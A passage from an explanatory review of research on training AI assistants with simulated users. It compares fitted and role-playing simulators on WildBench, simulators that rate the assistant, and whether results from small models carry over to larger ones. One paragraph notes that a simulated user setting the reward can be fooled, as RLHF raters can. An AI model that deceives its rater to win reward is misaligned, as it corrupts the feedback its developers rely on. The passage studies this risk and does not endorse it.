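The role-playing model may have been too small to be convincing. Suh and colleagues tested this with WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from real users. Language models check each response against a list of requirements. The persona simulator in the table is a role-playing model that is also told about the user's character, such as that the user is impatient. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

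| Simulator used in training | Size of simulator | Requirements met by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Simple role-playing | 14 | 53.6% |
| Role-playing with personas | 14 | 57.7% |
| Role-playing with personas, newer model | 32 | 59.2% |
| Fitted to real conversations | 7 | 60.7% |
| Fitted to real conversations | 14 | 61.5% |
| Fitted to real conversations | 32 | 64.8% |

Switching to the larger, newer role-playing model brought no statistically significant gain, and even the smallest fitted simulator did at least as well. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like real users. Its instructions tell it to act like a person but don't show it what people type. A fitted simulator learns from thousands of real messages, and a larger one imitates them more accurately, so the assistant practises with more realistic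 partners.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The study with 283 people also left out the larger simulators and included only the simplest kind of role-playing. Personas noticeably improved the WildBench results, so a better role-playing model might have exceeded 51 per cent with real users too.

Compared with simple role-playing, the fitted simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so understanding the user better matters less.

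### Simulators that rate the assistant

Suh and colleagues still needed outside judges to score each conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) gets the score from the user simulator instead. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a private evaluation of the assistant's last response, including a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note of whether the assistant followed the instructions. Real users often keep such opinions to themselves and may just rephrase the question after a poor answer.

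WildChat does not record what its users were thinking, so the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the conversations and write the missing evaluations. It classified 14 per cent of the users' later messages as criticism and about 1 per cent as praise. The rest were neutral, so a system that learned only from explicit criticism and praise would have had little feedback to learn from.

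The researchers measured how well the simulators' ratings correlated with those that real people had given in 909 other conversations, where 1 means that the rankings are identical and 0 means that there is no relationship. The simulators trained to evaluate the assistant reached 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models of the same size that were only instructed to act as users. The trained simulators' ratings therefore contain information about what people think, but are far from a substitute for asking them.

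In the final experiment, the researchers trained a small assistant using a simulator's own ratings as the reward. This raised the share of WildBench's requirements that the assistant met from 28.8 to 41.4 per cent. Training with the same simulator and an outside judge produced a score of 41.1 per cent but took more than twice as much computation. An assistant trained with a role-playing model and a judge reached 39.8 per cent. The saving in computation is the clearer result, because the differences between the three methods' scores are small and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the benchmark, had also written the evaluations used to train the simulator.

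Letting the simulated user set the reward also removes the protection against deception that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped a separate judge would provide. Naous and colleagues deliberately limited the simulator's thoughts to things a user could notice, which makes the simulated user more realistic but also means it can be fooled, as a rater can in RLHF.

### What small models can show about large ones

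The assistants these researchers trained were very small by 2026 standards. Suh and colleagues used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and tested only the larger one in their user study. Naous and colleagues' assistant had 1.5 billion parameters. REVOIR ran on bigger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, but nobody trained these models to use it, and none was among the most capable available.

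The same training might improve a frontier system less. Naous and colleagues' small assistant met fewer than a third of the requirements before training, and an assistant that starts out much better may already have learned whatever a simulated user could teach it. The advantage of the fitted simulators over role-playing is more likely to carry over, since it seems to come from how the simulator behaves rather than how capable the assistant is. But the largest simulators tested had 32 billion parameters, and a frontier model might role-play a user more convincingly.

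The recorded conversations may also be less representative of how people use newer assistants. Suh and colleagues fitted their simulator to conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As a check, they fitted another simulator to conversations from a different period with different models, and the assistant trained with the original fitted simulator still did best, scoring 82.8 against 76.8 for the runner-up. But people give longer and harder tasks to more capable assistants, and five messages from each side may not be enough to represent those tasks. Testing this would require repeating the study with a frontier assistant, recent conversations and real users.
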